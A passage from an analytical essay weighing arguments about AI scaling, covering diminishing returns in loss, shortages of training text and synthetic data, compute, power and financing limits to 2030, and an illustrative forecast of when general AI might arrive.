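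Halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times more compute instead of a million. The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would each have removed nearly half of the avoidable loss, which makes it less puzzling that users noticed them. Ord also argues that returns are even worse than a power law, because the curve in Hoffmann's paper bends away from a straight line. The floor weakens this argument, since it would make the curve for total loss bend this way even if avoidable loss kept falling as a steady power law.

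A sceptic can reply that a factor of 90 per halving is still enormous, since three halvings multiply the compute needed by more than 700,000. The required compute also rises as roughly the 6.5th power of accuracy, well above the usual limit of three. The floor itself is only an estimate from curve fitting, and a different floor would change the exponent. These replies seem correct. Returns measured from the floor look far better than Ord's headline figure suggests, but they are still poor.

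### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

Even avoidable loss is only a stand-in for what people care about. Hoffmann's formula gives a predicted loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of less than 3%. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

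A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in ability, partly because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy or unimportant. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.0045, about a quarter of 1% of the loss at today's levels.

Errors also compound over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task that it completes half the time has

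number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. The more accurate model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can do tasks ten times as long.

They tested this by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn they told the model which word to look up and asked for the running total. All except the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns.

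The sceptic has two good answers. First, lower loss doesn't reliably improve every skill. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that while average loss falls smoothly, performance on some tasks levels off and on others gets worse. Second, the formula for long tasks relates task length to accuracy, but not accuracy to compute. When accuracy is near 100%, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. If halving the error rate took 90 times more compute, so would doubling the length. Sinha and colleagues didn't estimate the relationship between compute and accuracy, because they had no more than four model sizes from any one family. Their formula also assumes constant accuracy throughout a task, but in their experiments accuracy fell, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

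### Scales without natural units

Whether gains count as "linear" depends on the scale, as Ord's point about Elo ratings showed. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by four. Returns still diminish on this scale, because it takes ten times the computing power to multiply the odds by four.

Thorstad anticipates complaints about the choice of measures and invites critics to supply a plausible one that has grown exponentially. The challenge is fair, but three of the five measures in Thompson's study could never have grown that way, because forecast errors can't fall below zero and neither protein scores nor drilling success can exceed 100%. Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, so even a company that started with no successful wells would reach 100% after fewer than three such increases.

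METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI, has proposed measuring a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every seven months. According to METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), training compute was doubling every six to ten months. Time horizons had therefore grown roughly in proportion to compute, with little sign of diminishing returns. But algorithms and training methods improved over the same years, so compute doesn't explain all of the growth.

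The same models' progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from 38 tests into one score, on which the best models have improved by a steady 0.55 points a year. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The score predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, and in the fitted conversion that gain of about one point corresponds to a time horizon nearly fifty times as long.

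Neither scale has a natural unit. Zero on the combined score is the difficulty of one particular test, and a different zero or step size would fit the data equally well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention (*Frontier Lag*, 2026), so calling GPT-5 15% more capable would be meaningless.

Time horizons use familiar units, but equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute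 that time horizons have grown exponentially.

Sceptics can fairly object that an exponential curve is weak evidence if its advocates chose the scale that produced it. Thorstad also asks those advocates to explain why growth on their chosen measure would give AI the abilities they expect. A longer time horizon for software tasks doesn't necessarily mean a proportional increase in the ability to do research or run a company.

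The choice of scale matters less for the arrival premise, because relabelling the scale doesn't change how much compute a model needs to match people at a task. But nobody can tell from the shape of a curve, whether straight or exponential, how much more improvement is needed to reach general AI.

### Value per unit of improvement

Small technical gains can be worth a lot of money. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth more than $30 billion a year to the American economy, which may justify using a great deal of computing power to make them a third of a degree more accurate. An average offshore oil well costs about $650 million, so avoiding one dry well could pay for a large computer.

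Employers usually pay people for their time, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that the value of an AI system may likewise depend on the length of the tasks it can finish. If so, short tests would understate the return on further investment. Ord also accepts that profits may rise much faster than technical scores. If profits rose proportionally faster than spending, each extra dollar would earn more than the last. Ord thinks this would explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can.

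This is possible but has not yet been shown. A system that makes one serious mistake per project may be worth little until it makes almost none, and the last few errors may be the most expensive to remove. High value would give developers a reason to keep paying for technical gains as long as they could obtain the chips, power and data, but it wouldn't improve the technical returns.

### Impressive over time, poor per unit of resources

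Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but he does not conclude that scaling has failed. Progress has been impressive per year despite being poor per unit of compute, because developers increased compute so quickly. Quadrupling compute every year was a remarkable logistical feat, but most people should count it as a cost of progress, not a benefit.

This also explains why Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of Kaplan's paper who now runs Anthropic, found the laws so exciting. In 2020 even the largest training runs were cheap for a big company, so developers could afford to multiply their spending thousands of times. They could accept poor returns as long as the money lasted until they built a technology that might do more than half of all human work.

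Ord adds that the inefficiency of current methods is a reason to expect surprises. People become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn. If someone discovered one, developers could immediately use it in the huge data centres they have built for current methods, and capabilities might jump.

Without such a discovery, the pace depends on how fast effective compute grows. Ord estimates that it grows about twelvefold a year, with compute growing fourfold and algorithms improving threefold. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute brings an equal gain on some chosen measure of ability. As long as the twelvefold growth continues, ability rises by the same amount each year, and diminishing returns cause no slowdown. If the growth of compute fell to 36% a year, the average in Cotra's projection to 2100, and algorithms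 kept improving threefold a year, yearly gains in ability would fall to a little under 60% of the present rate. If algorithms also stopped improving, yearly gains would fall to about 12% of the present rate.

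## Whether training data will run out

Extra compute improves a model as fast as the scaling laws predict only if the training text grows too. Hoffmann and colleagues found that text should grow with the square root of compute, so a fivefold yearly increase in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at only about 3% a year.

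The data objection builds on this mismatch:

1. To keep improving through pre-training, models need more text as they get larger.
2. The stock of text written by people is finite and grows slowly.
3. Substitutes for fresh human text are worse.
4. So the gains from pre-training will fade once developers have used the stock.

The conclusion is only about pre-training. It threatens the ten-year claim if the later stages of training can't make up the difference.

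### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study for Epoch AI that they thoroughly revised in 2024. They estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

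"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. Developers can also use the same text several times, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by up to five. After both adjustments, it estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

"Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) combines two projections of the demand for training text. The first extends the trend across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, whose training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with the largest holding around 10 trillion tokens. The second assumes that training sets grow with the square root of the compute developers can afford, so growth slows after about 2030. In the median estimate, demand catches up with the stock of public human-written text in 2028,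 with an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. Training smaller models on more text makes them cheaper to run but brings the date forward, to 2027 if companies use five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.

The first version of the study forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain that two findings changed their minds. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock of usable text about five times larger. Repeating text in training also did little harm, which enlarged the estimate another two to five times. The amount of text in the world had hardly changed, but the forecast moved by four years in about nineteen months because the researchers revised their view of which text is usable, and that view could change again.

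### Training sets in 2026

Published training sets grew quickly until 2025. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-3 had 0.37 trillion tokens in 2020, Meta's Llama 3 had 15 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 had 36 trillion in April 2025. The figures that developers published in 2026 are no higher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion for the larger one. Nvidia used 20 trillion for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and the developer Reflection used 23.8 trillion for the one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If training sets had gone on growing 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's size, the largest would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026. (Epoch AI does list one much higher figure, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it.)

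This doesn't mean that text has run out. Thirty-three trillion tokens is about a ninth of the estimated stock, and even if growth resumed at the old rate, training sets would not match that stock until 2029. The companies with the strongest models also keep their figures secret. But developers do seem to be short of good text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating the best web text several times in training and leaving out large pools of medium-quality text.

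Training data is already scarce in some languages. *Arkios* (2026), which describes an English and Nepali model, reports finding only about 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali text. It calls this the binding constraint on the model's Nepali and expects that a larger model would improve mainly in English.

### The floor under the loss

Hoffmann's formula shows what happens when text stops growing. As the model gets larger without limit, the term for model size shrinks to nothing, which leaves

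lowest loss = 1.69 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The table gives this floor for a training set like Llama 3's and for the whole estimated stock. The last column shows how much compute would reach the same loss if text were unlimited and the developer split compute optimally between model size and text.

| Training text | Lowest loss | Avoidable part | Compute for the same loss with unlimited text |
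|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 1.77 | 0.08 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 1.73 | 0.04 | 10^29 |

A shortage of text matters even though twenty times as much would lower the floor on loss by only 0.05, less than 3% of the total. That 0.05 is more than half of the avoidable loss that remains at 15 trillion tokens. With unlimited text, a developer would need about 240 times as much compute to get the same improvement, whereas training GPT-4 took only about 70 times as much as training GPT-3.

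We also can't infer from the loss floor where ability stops, because small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do. These figures extrapolate far beyond Hoffmann's experiments, and they treat all 300 trillion tokens as fresh text, although that estimate already counts repeats.

A developer who runs short of text can still improve a model by making it larger. Hoffmann's constants imply that the gain is at most equivalent to about a fiftyfold increase in optimally allocated compute. Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate a gain equivalent to up to two orders of magnitude more compute, followed by a plateau.

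DeepSeek trained two models on almost the same amount of text, one using 49 billion parameters for each token and the other 13 billion. After pre-training, the larger model scored 55% on a test of factual recall and the smaller one 30%. On a set of mathematics problems they scored 64.5% and 57.4%, and on a broad reasoning test their scores were nearly equal. The extra size seems to have greatly improved recall of the training text, with smaller gains elsewhere.

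### Using the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their results. For up to about four passes, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text. Further passes still helped until about the sixteenth, then added little, and stopped helping at around forty.

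Repeating data can therefore raise a dataset's effective size only up to a ceiling, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. Drawing on Muennighoff's work, Villalobos and colleagues put the ceiling at three to fifteen times the original size, but used five as their upper figure because reaching fifteen would take a very wasteful number of passes. Reflection has so far repeated its data much less than this limit allows. Its 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.7 passes. Four passes would have given it about 55 trillion.

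Hoffmann's formula can't describe the effects of repeating data, because it counts a repeated token as new. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the formula also leaves out *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Bryant's replacement formula favours smaller datasets and more passes over them as text becomes more expensive.

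Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of text but no limit on compute. The main obstacle was overfitting. With standard methods, loss started to rise after too many passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then made the usual penalty on large parameter values, which discourages memorising, up to 30 times stronger. With this change, larger models did consistently better, and the best achievable loss fell from 3.75 to a projected 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the projection to 3.17. They estimated that the standard method would need five times as much text to match that.

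So the floor depends on how developers train as well as on how much text they have. If the fivefold saving held at large scale, Hoffmann's formula implies that it would be worth about twenty times more compute. It is far from certain that the saving would hold, because the largest of these experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. A further test by Kim and colleagues is more encouraging. They gave an existing Llama model with three billion parameters extra training on mathematical text. Averaging the predictions of eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens gave a score of 40.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens.

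### Text written by models

Language models can produce almost any amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The worry is that training on such text leads to *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. According to *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each model trained on an earlier model's output loses some of the rarer material, until later models no longer reflect what the original text was like.

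In the simplest case of model collapse, someone repeatedly draws a sample of numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to the sample, and draws the next sample from the new curve. Rare values tend to drop out, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that the spread eventually shrinks to zero, so every number is the same.

This procedure throws away the original data after the first round, which no developer has any reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) kept the human data and added each new batch of synthetic data to it, and the models no longer collapsed. Seddik and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic text alone, but avoidable in a mixture if the synthetic share is small enough. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one study in which collapse persisted in mixtures and another which argued that keeping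 the old data only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines collapse as a model's error growing without limit, which is one of at least four related phenomena it identifies in the literature. The milder possibilities matter more for the data objection, because synthetic text could do a model no harm and still fail as a substitute if it teaches the model less than fresh human text would.

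Fairly good evidence from 2026 indicates that developers now use synthetic text on a huge scale, mostly by having models rewrite human text, which keeps it tied to the original. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token mix, and about 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text. DeepSeek still filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse.

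Nvidia measured the effect of adding synthetic questions and answers during a further 100 billion tokens of training. Scores rose from 30.8 to 41.9 on a test of graduate-level science and from 64.8 to 66.6 on a broad test of knowledge, while mathematics scores hardly changed. Nvidia had modelled the questions on the practice sets of public tests, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tests' format.

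*It's All Training* (2026) describes training models without ordinary human text. The researchers used models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on this material scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained with the same compute on the English Wikipedia or on educational documents. It did worse than comparable public models on questions that need broad web knowledge, as one would expect from such a narrow source.

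A sceptic can answer that the models that wrote the questions and answers had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and that the researchers had tuned those models on the output of a leading model. The experiment shows that a small model can learn very efficiently from a stronger one, but it doesn't show that the strongest model in the world could write the training data for its successor.

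That seems to me too quick as a general dismissal, but it identifies the right gap.

Training on model-written text can improve a model even when the teacher that wrote the text is no stronger. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model's loss was about 3.43, while its teacher's was 3.57. *It's All Training* also cites a 2025 study that found diminishing returns from using rewriting models with more than about 3 billion parameters. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from putting the same facts in a form that is easier to learn. Nobody has shown how many times developers can repeat such gains at the largest scale.

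### Images, video and private text

Models can also learn from images and video. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as equivalent to about 30 tokens of text. They estimate the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and conclude that this is too little to prevent a bottleneck. Adding it to the indexed web would make the raw stock about four times as large. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a fourfold increase would delay a bottleneck by less than two years, even if models learned as much from an image or a second of video as from 30 tokens of text.

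The same arithmetic applies to any source that enlarges the stock only once. Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues think using them would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. Using private messages would also seriously violate privacy, and competing companies control them. Paying people to write enough new text is impractical, since ten million full-time typists would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

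### Answers that a computer can check

A more promising source is a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem many times, and a program such as a proof checker or software tests picks out the attempts that work. The checker adds information the model lacked, so the selected answers can be better than the model's usual output, and training on them need not lead to collapse. Villalobos and colleagues give two early examples from Google DeepMind: AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems.

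By 2026, reinforcement learning on model-generated attempts had become a major part of training. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, and its model's scores were still improving at the end. This training did not require a proportional increase in human text.

Work that is hard to check remains the weak point. DeepSeek has its model grade its own attempts at such work against written criteria, with help from a small set of human judgements. The company reports good results, but a model can't reliably correct mistakes it doesn't recognise. The data objection is therefore strongest against general AI, and not just against pre-training, when it focuses on skills such as management or original research, where human examples are limited and no program can mark the answers.

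### How little text people need

Human learning is the clearest evidence that a shortage of text need not stop progress. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day from birth to age 20 would read about 900 million words, or 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 30,000 times as much.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because people also learn by seeing, hearing and doing. Counting 16 hours of sight a day at 30 tokens a second would add about 13 billion tokens, which still leaves the model with over 2,000 times as much data as a person. But 30 tokens a second is a rough convention, and a higher figure could close much of the gap. People also start with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If that inheritance explains most of why people learn so efficiently, developers might need a long search of their own to build a machine that can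 match them.

Even with these allowances, Ord is right that much more efficient learning must be possible. But we can't tell from the human example when anyone will find out how to build a machine that learns this way. Researchers have known about the example since the field began, and Kim and colleagues found only a fivefold saving, while the gap is a factor of thousands. Villalobos and colleagues are optimistic because companies have spent far less on data than on chips, and would presumably redirect money and talent if text became the main constraint. That makes a solution before 2100 quite likely, but a forecast of general AI within ten years depends on synthetic text and checked answers continuing to work in the meantime.

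## Rising costs of training, chips and electricity

Even if developers find enough data, they still have to pay for computing. Each record-setting training run needs more chips, electricity and money than the last, while the world economy that supplies them grows by only a few per cent a year. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year, as it did from 2016 to 2023, it would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about eight years (2.4^8 is about 1,100). Less than six years later, a single run would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Growth at this rate has to end, so the dispute is over when it will end and how capable AI will be by then.

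### What a training run costs

The 2.4-fold figure comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated costs for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Because developers can reuse chips, the paper's chip cost for each run included only the value the chips lost during that run. It started from the purchase price, assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out, and added networking and electricity. The 90% interval for yearly cost growth is 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold. Pricing the chip time at cloud rental rates gave nearly the same growth, but the costs were about twice as high.

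This method puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million. Including the chip time for experiments and failed attempts raises the hardware cost to $90 million, and buying all the chips outright would have cost about $800 million. For GPT-4 and three other models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated what developers paid their researchers and engineers. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. If the historical trend continued, the most expensive training run would cost about a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The estimates leave out the cost of data centre buildings and of buying training data.

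Developers now publish too little for anyone to check that projection, but their total spending on compute is better known. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they don't show what one training run costs.

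Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, faster than its cost, partly because each dollar has bought more computing. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips became more cost-effective, which Epoch AI puts at around 30% a year. Over 75 years that would still amount to eight or nine orders of magnitude, close to Dung's ten. A ceiling on spending therefore weakens the possibility claim only slightly, provided that chips keep improving until 2100, but it weakens the ten-year claim far more.

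### Physical limits up to 2030

However much a developer can spend, training is limited by how many chips can be made and how much electricity can be delivered. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for each constraint. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was standard at the time.

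| Constraint | Supply for one training run by 2030 | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
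| Delay inside the run | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The electricity estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were using about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

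Electricity is affordable at this scale. Even if developers had to pay for new power stations, Epoch AI estimated that power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Getting the power in time is harder. A gas plant can take under two years to build, but transmission lines typically take about ten, and new plants had recently been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Spreading a training run across many sites helps because each site can draw on a different part of the grid.

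Chip manufacturers had plenty of capacity to make processors but too little for the last stages of production, when the processors are packaged with the fast memory they need. Epoch AI's central estimate was that a single developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, enough for a run several times larger than the trend requires.

The last constraint, delay, comes from steps that chips must carry out in sequence. A model learns from text in batches, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order while the chips exchange results. Adding chips lets a developer process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches hardly speed up learning. A run that must finish within nine months can therefore process only a limited number of batches, however many chips it uses. The resulting limit on the size of a training run is well above the 2030 trend,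 and developers could raise it by connecting chips differently.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. The ranges are wide, but if compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated limit changes the date at which growth reaches it by less than two years.

Later evidence mostly supports this conclusion for the next few years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade, and listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of more than threefold a year. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has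 been growing only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach that share in about three years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's stock.

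Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth beyond that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, because companies would keep the chips they had already bought and could add to them even with a constant yearly budget.

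### What the money buys

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in its report *Scaling AI* how often a model would write a working computer program, given different computing budgets.

| Computing budget | Programs that work | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

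The first tenfold increase in the budget raises the success rate by ten percentage points, and the next raises it by five. The last ten points require another thousandfold increase. Returns look slightly better when measured by the failure rate, since each tenfold increase removes between a fifth and a third of the remaining failures, with no sign of a sudden stop. They are still poor, because halving the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes an additional $999 billion.

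CSET itself gave the best reason not to use these figures as a forecast, which is that record success rates were already higher than the trillion-dollar prediction because people had found better ways to use existing models. The table is therefore a fair estimate of what spending would achieve without new ideas. CSET also saw early signs that the compute used for the largest models was growing more slowly, but the leading companies have since multiplied their spending many times.

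### Whether revenue can pay for it

OpenAI has suggested that its spending pays for itself. In a blog post, the company used side-by-side graphs to show that its compute and revenue were both tripling each year. It described a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers pay for more compute.

Ord disputed this in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). If tripling compute always caused revenue to triple, revenue would have had to stay exactly proportional to compute while training methods changed, competitors arrived and OpenAI ran out of easy new customers. Ord thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence, especially since a model's prediction error falls so slowly with compute. He thinks it more likely that rising revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. He doubts that ten times the compute in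 one year would have brought in ten times the revenue.

The comparison with prediction error is weak, because a small drop in error can be worth a lot of money. Ord's point about causation is much stronger, because serving customers also takes chips, so compute and revenue would tend to rise together even if larger training runs added nothing.

OpenAI's revenue was still almost tripling year over year in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss was up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter, but revenue grew faster, so OpenAI's loss for each dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

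Then revenue growth seems to have stopped, at least for a while. Annualized revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and is having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at that pace but not if its spending keeps tripling. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

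Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a limit on the whole industry. Forlini links the lull partly to a poorly received model and describes strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, so some of the missing revenue may have gone to rivals. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*), which is more than it spent on compute in the third quarter. In November, it raised $81 billion in the largest sale of shares to the public ever, according to Landymore (2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

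You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. This total is a little inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. You and Bye add that if this revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. Revenue therefore can't fund exponentially growing spending for long unless AI transforms the economy.

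Borrowing can cover the gap between spending and revenue for a time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt pays for chips that Anthropic leases from a company set up for the purpose. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders with that protection, who are also repaid first, accepted 5.75% interest on most of their loans, while those without it wanted 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

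That seems right for the deals already signed, but the arrangement relies on guarantors whose own fortunes depend on AI. Google, which backs the data centres in the same programme, is one of five large technology companies whose combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, borrowers and guarantors would get into financial difficulty at the same time. The Information describes capital as already "the primary bottleneck", with data centres likely to need nearly $7 trillion by 2030.

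### Soon or much later

The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that if compute has driven much of AI's progress, and its growth has to slow around 2030, general AI is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any year after it. It estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase like the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. If AI hasn't reached the crucial level of ability when the slowdown begins, the essay argues, getting there might take decades.

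Suppose, to use invented odds, that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing general AI if earlier increases haven't. Each year until 2030, compute grows fourfold and algorithms make it three times as productive. After that, compute grows 35% a year, about as fast as chips get cheaper, and the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

| Period | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Chance of general AI per year |
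|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2030 | 4-fold | 3-fold | 11% |
| After 2030, algorithms keep their pace | 1.35-fold | 3-fold | 6% |
| After 2030, algorithms slow down | 1.35-fold | 1.7-fold | 4% |
| After 2030, algorithms stop improving | 1.35-fold | None | 1.4% |

If algorithms slow down as in the third row, general AI has a 37% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2050, and a 30% chance of arriving later. It is about as likely to arrive in the four fast years as in the next twenty. A critic who expects compute growth to slow therefore has reason to push the later part of a forecast back by decades, but not to conclude that general AI will never come.

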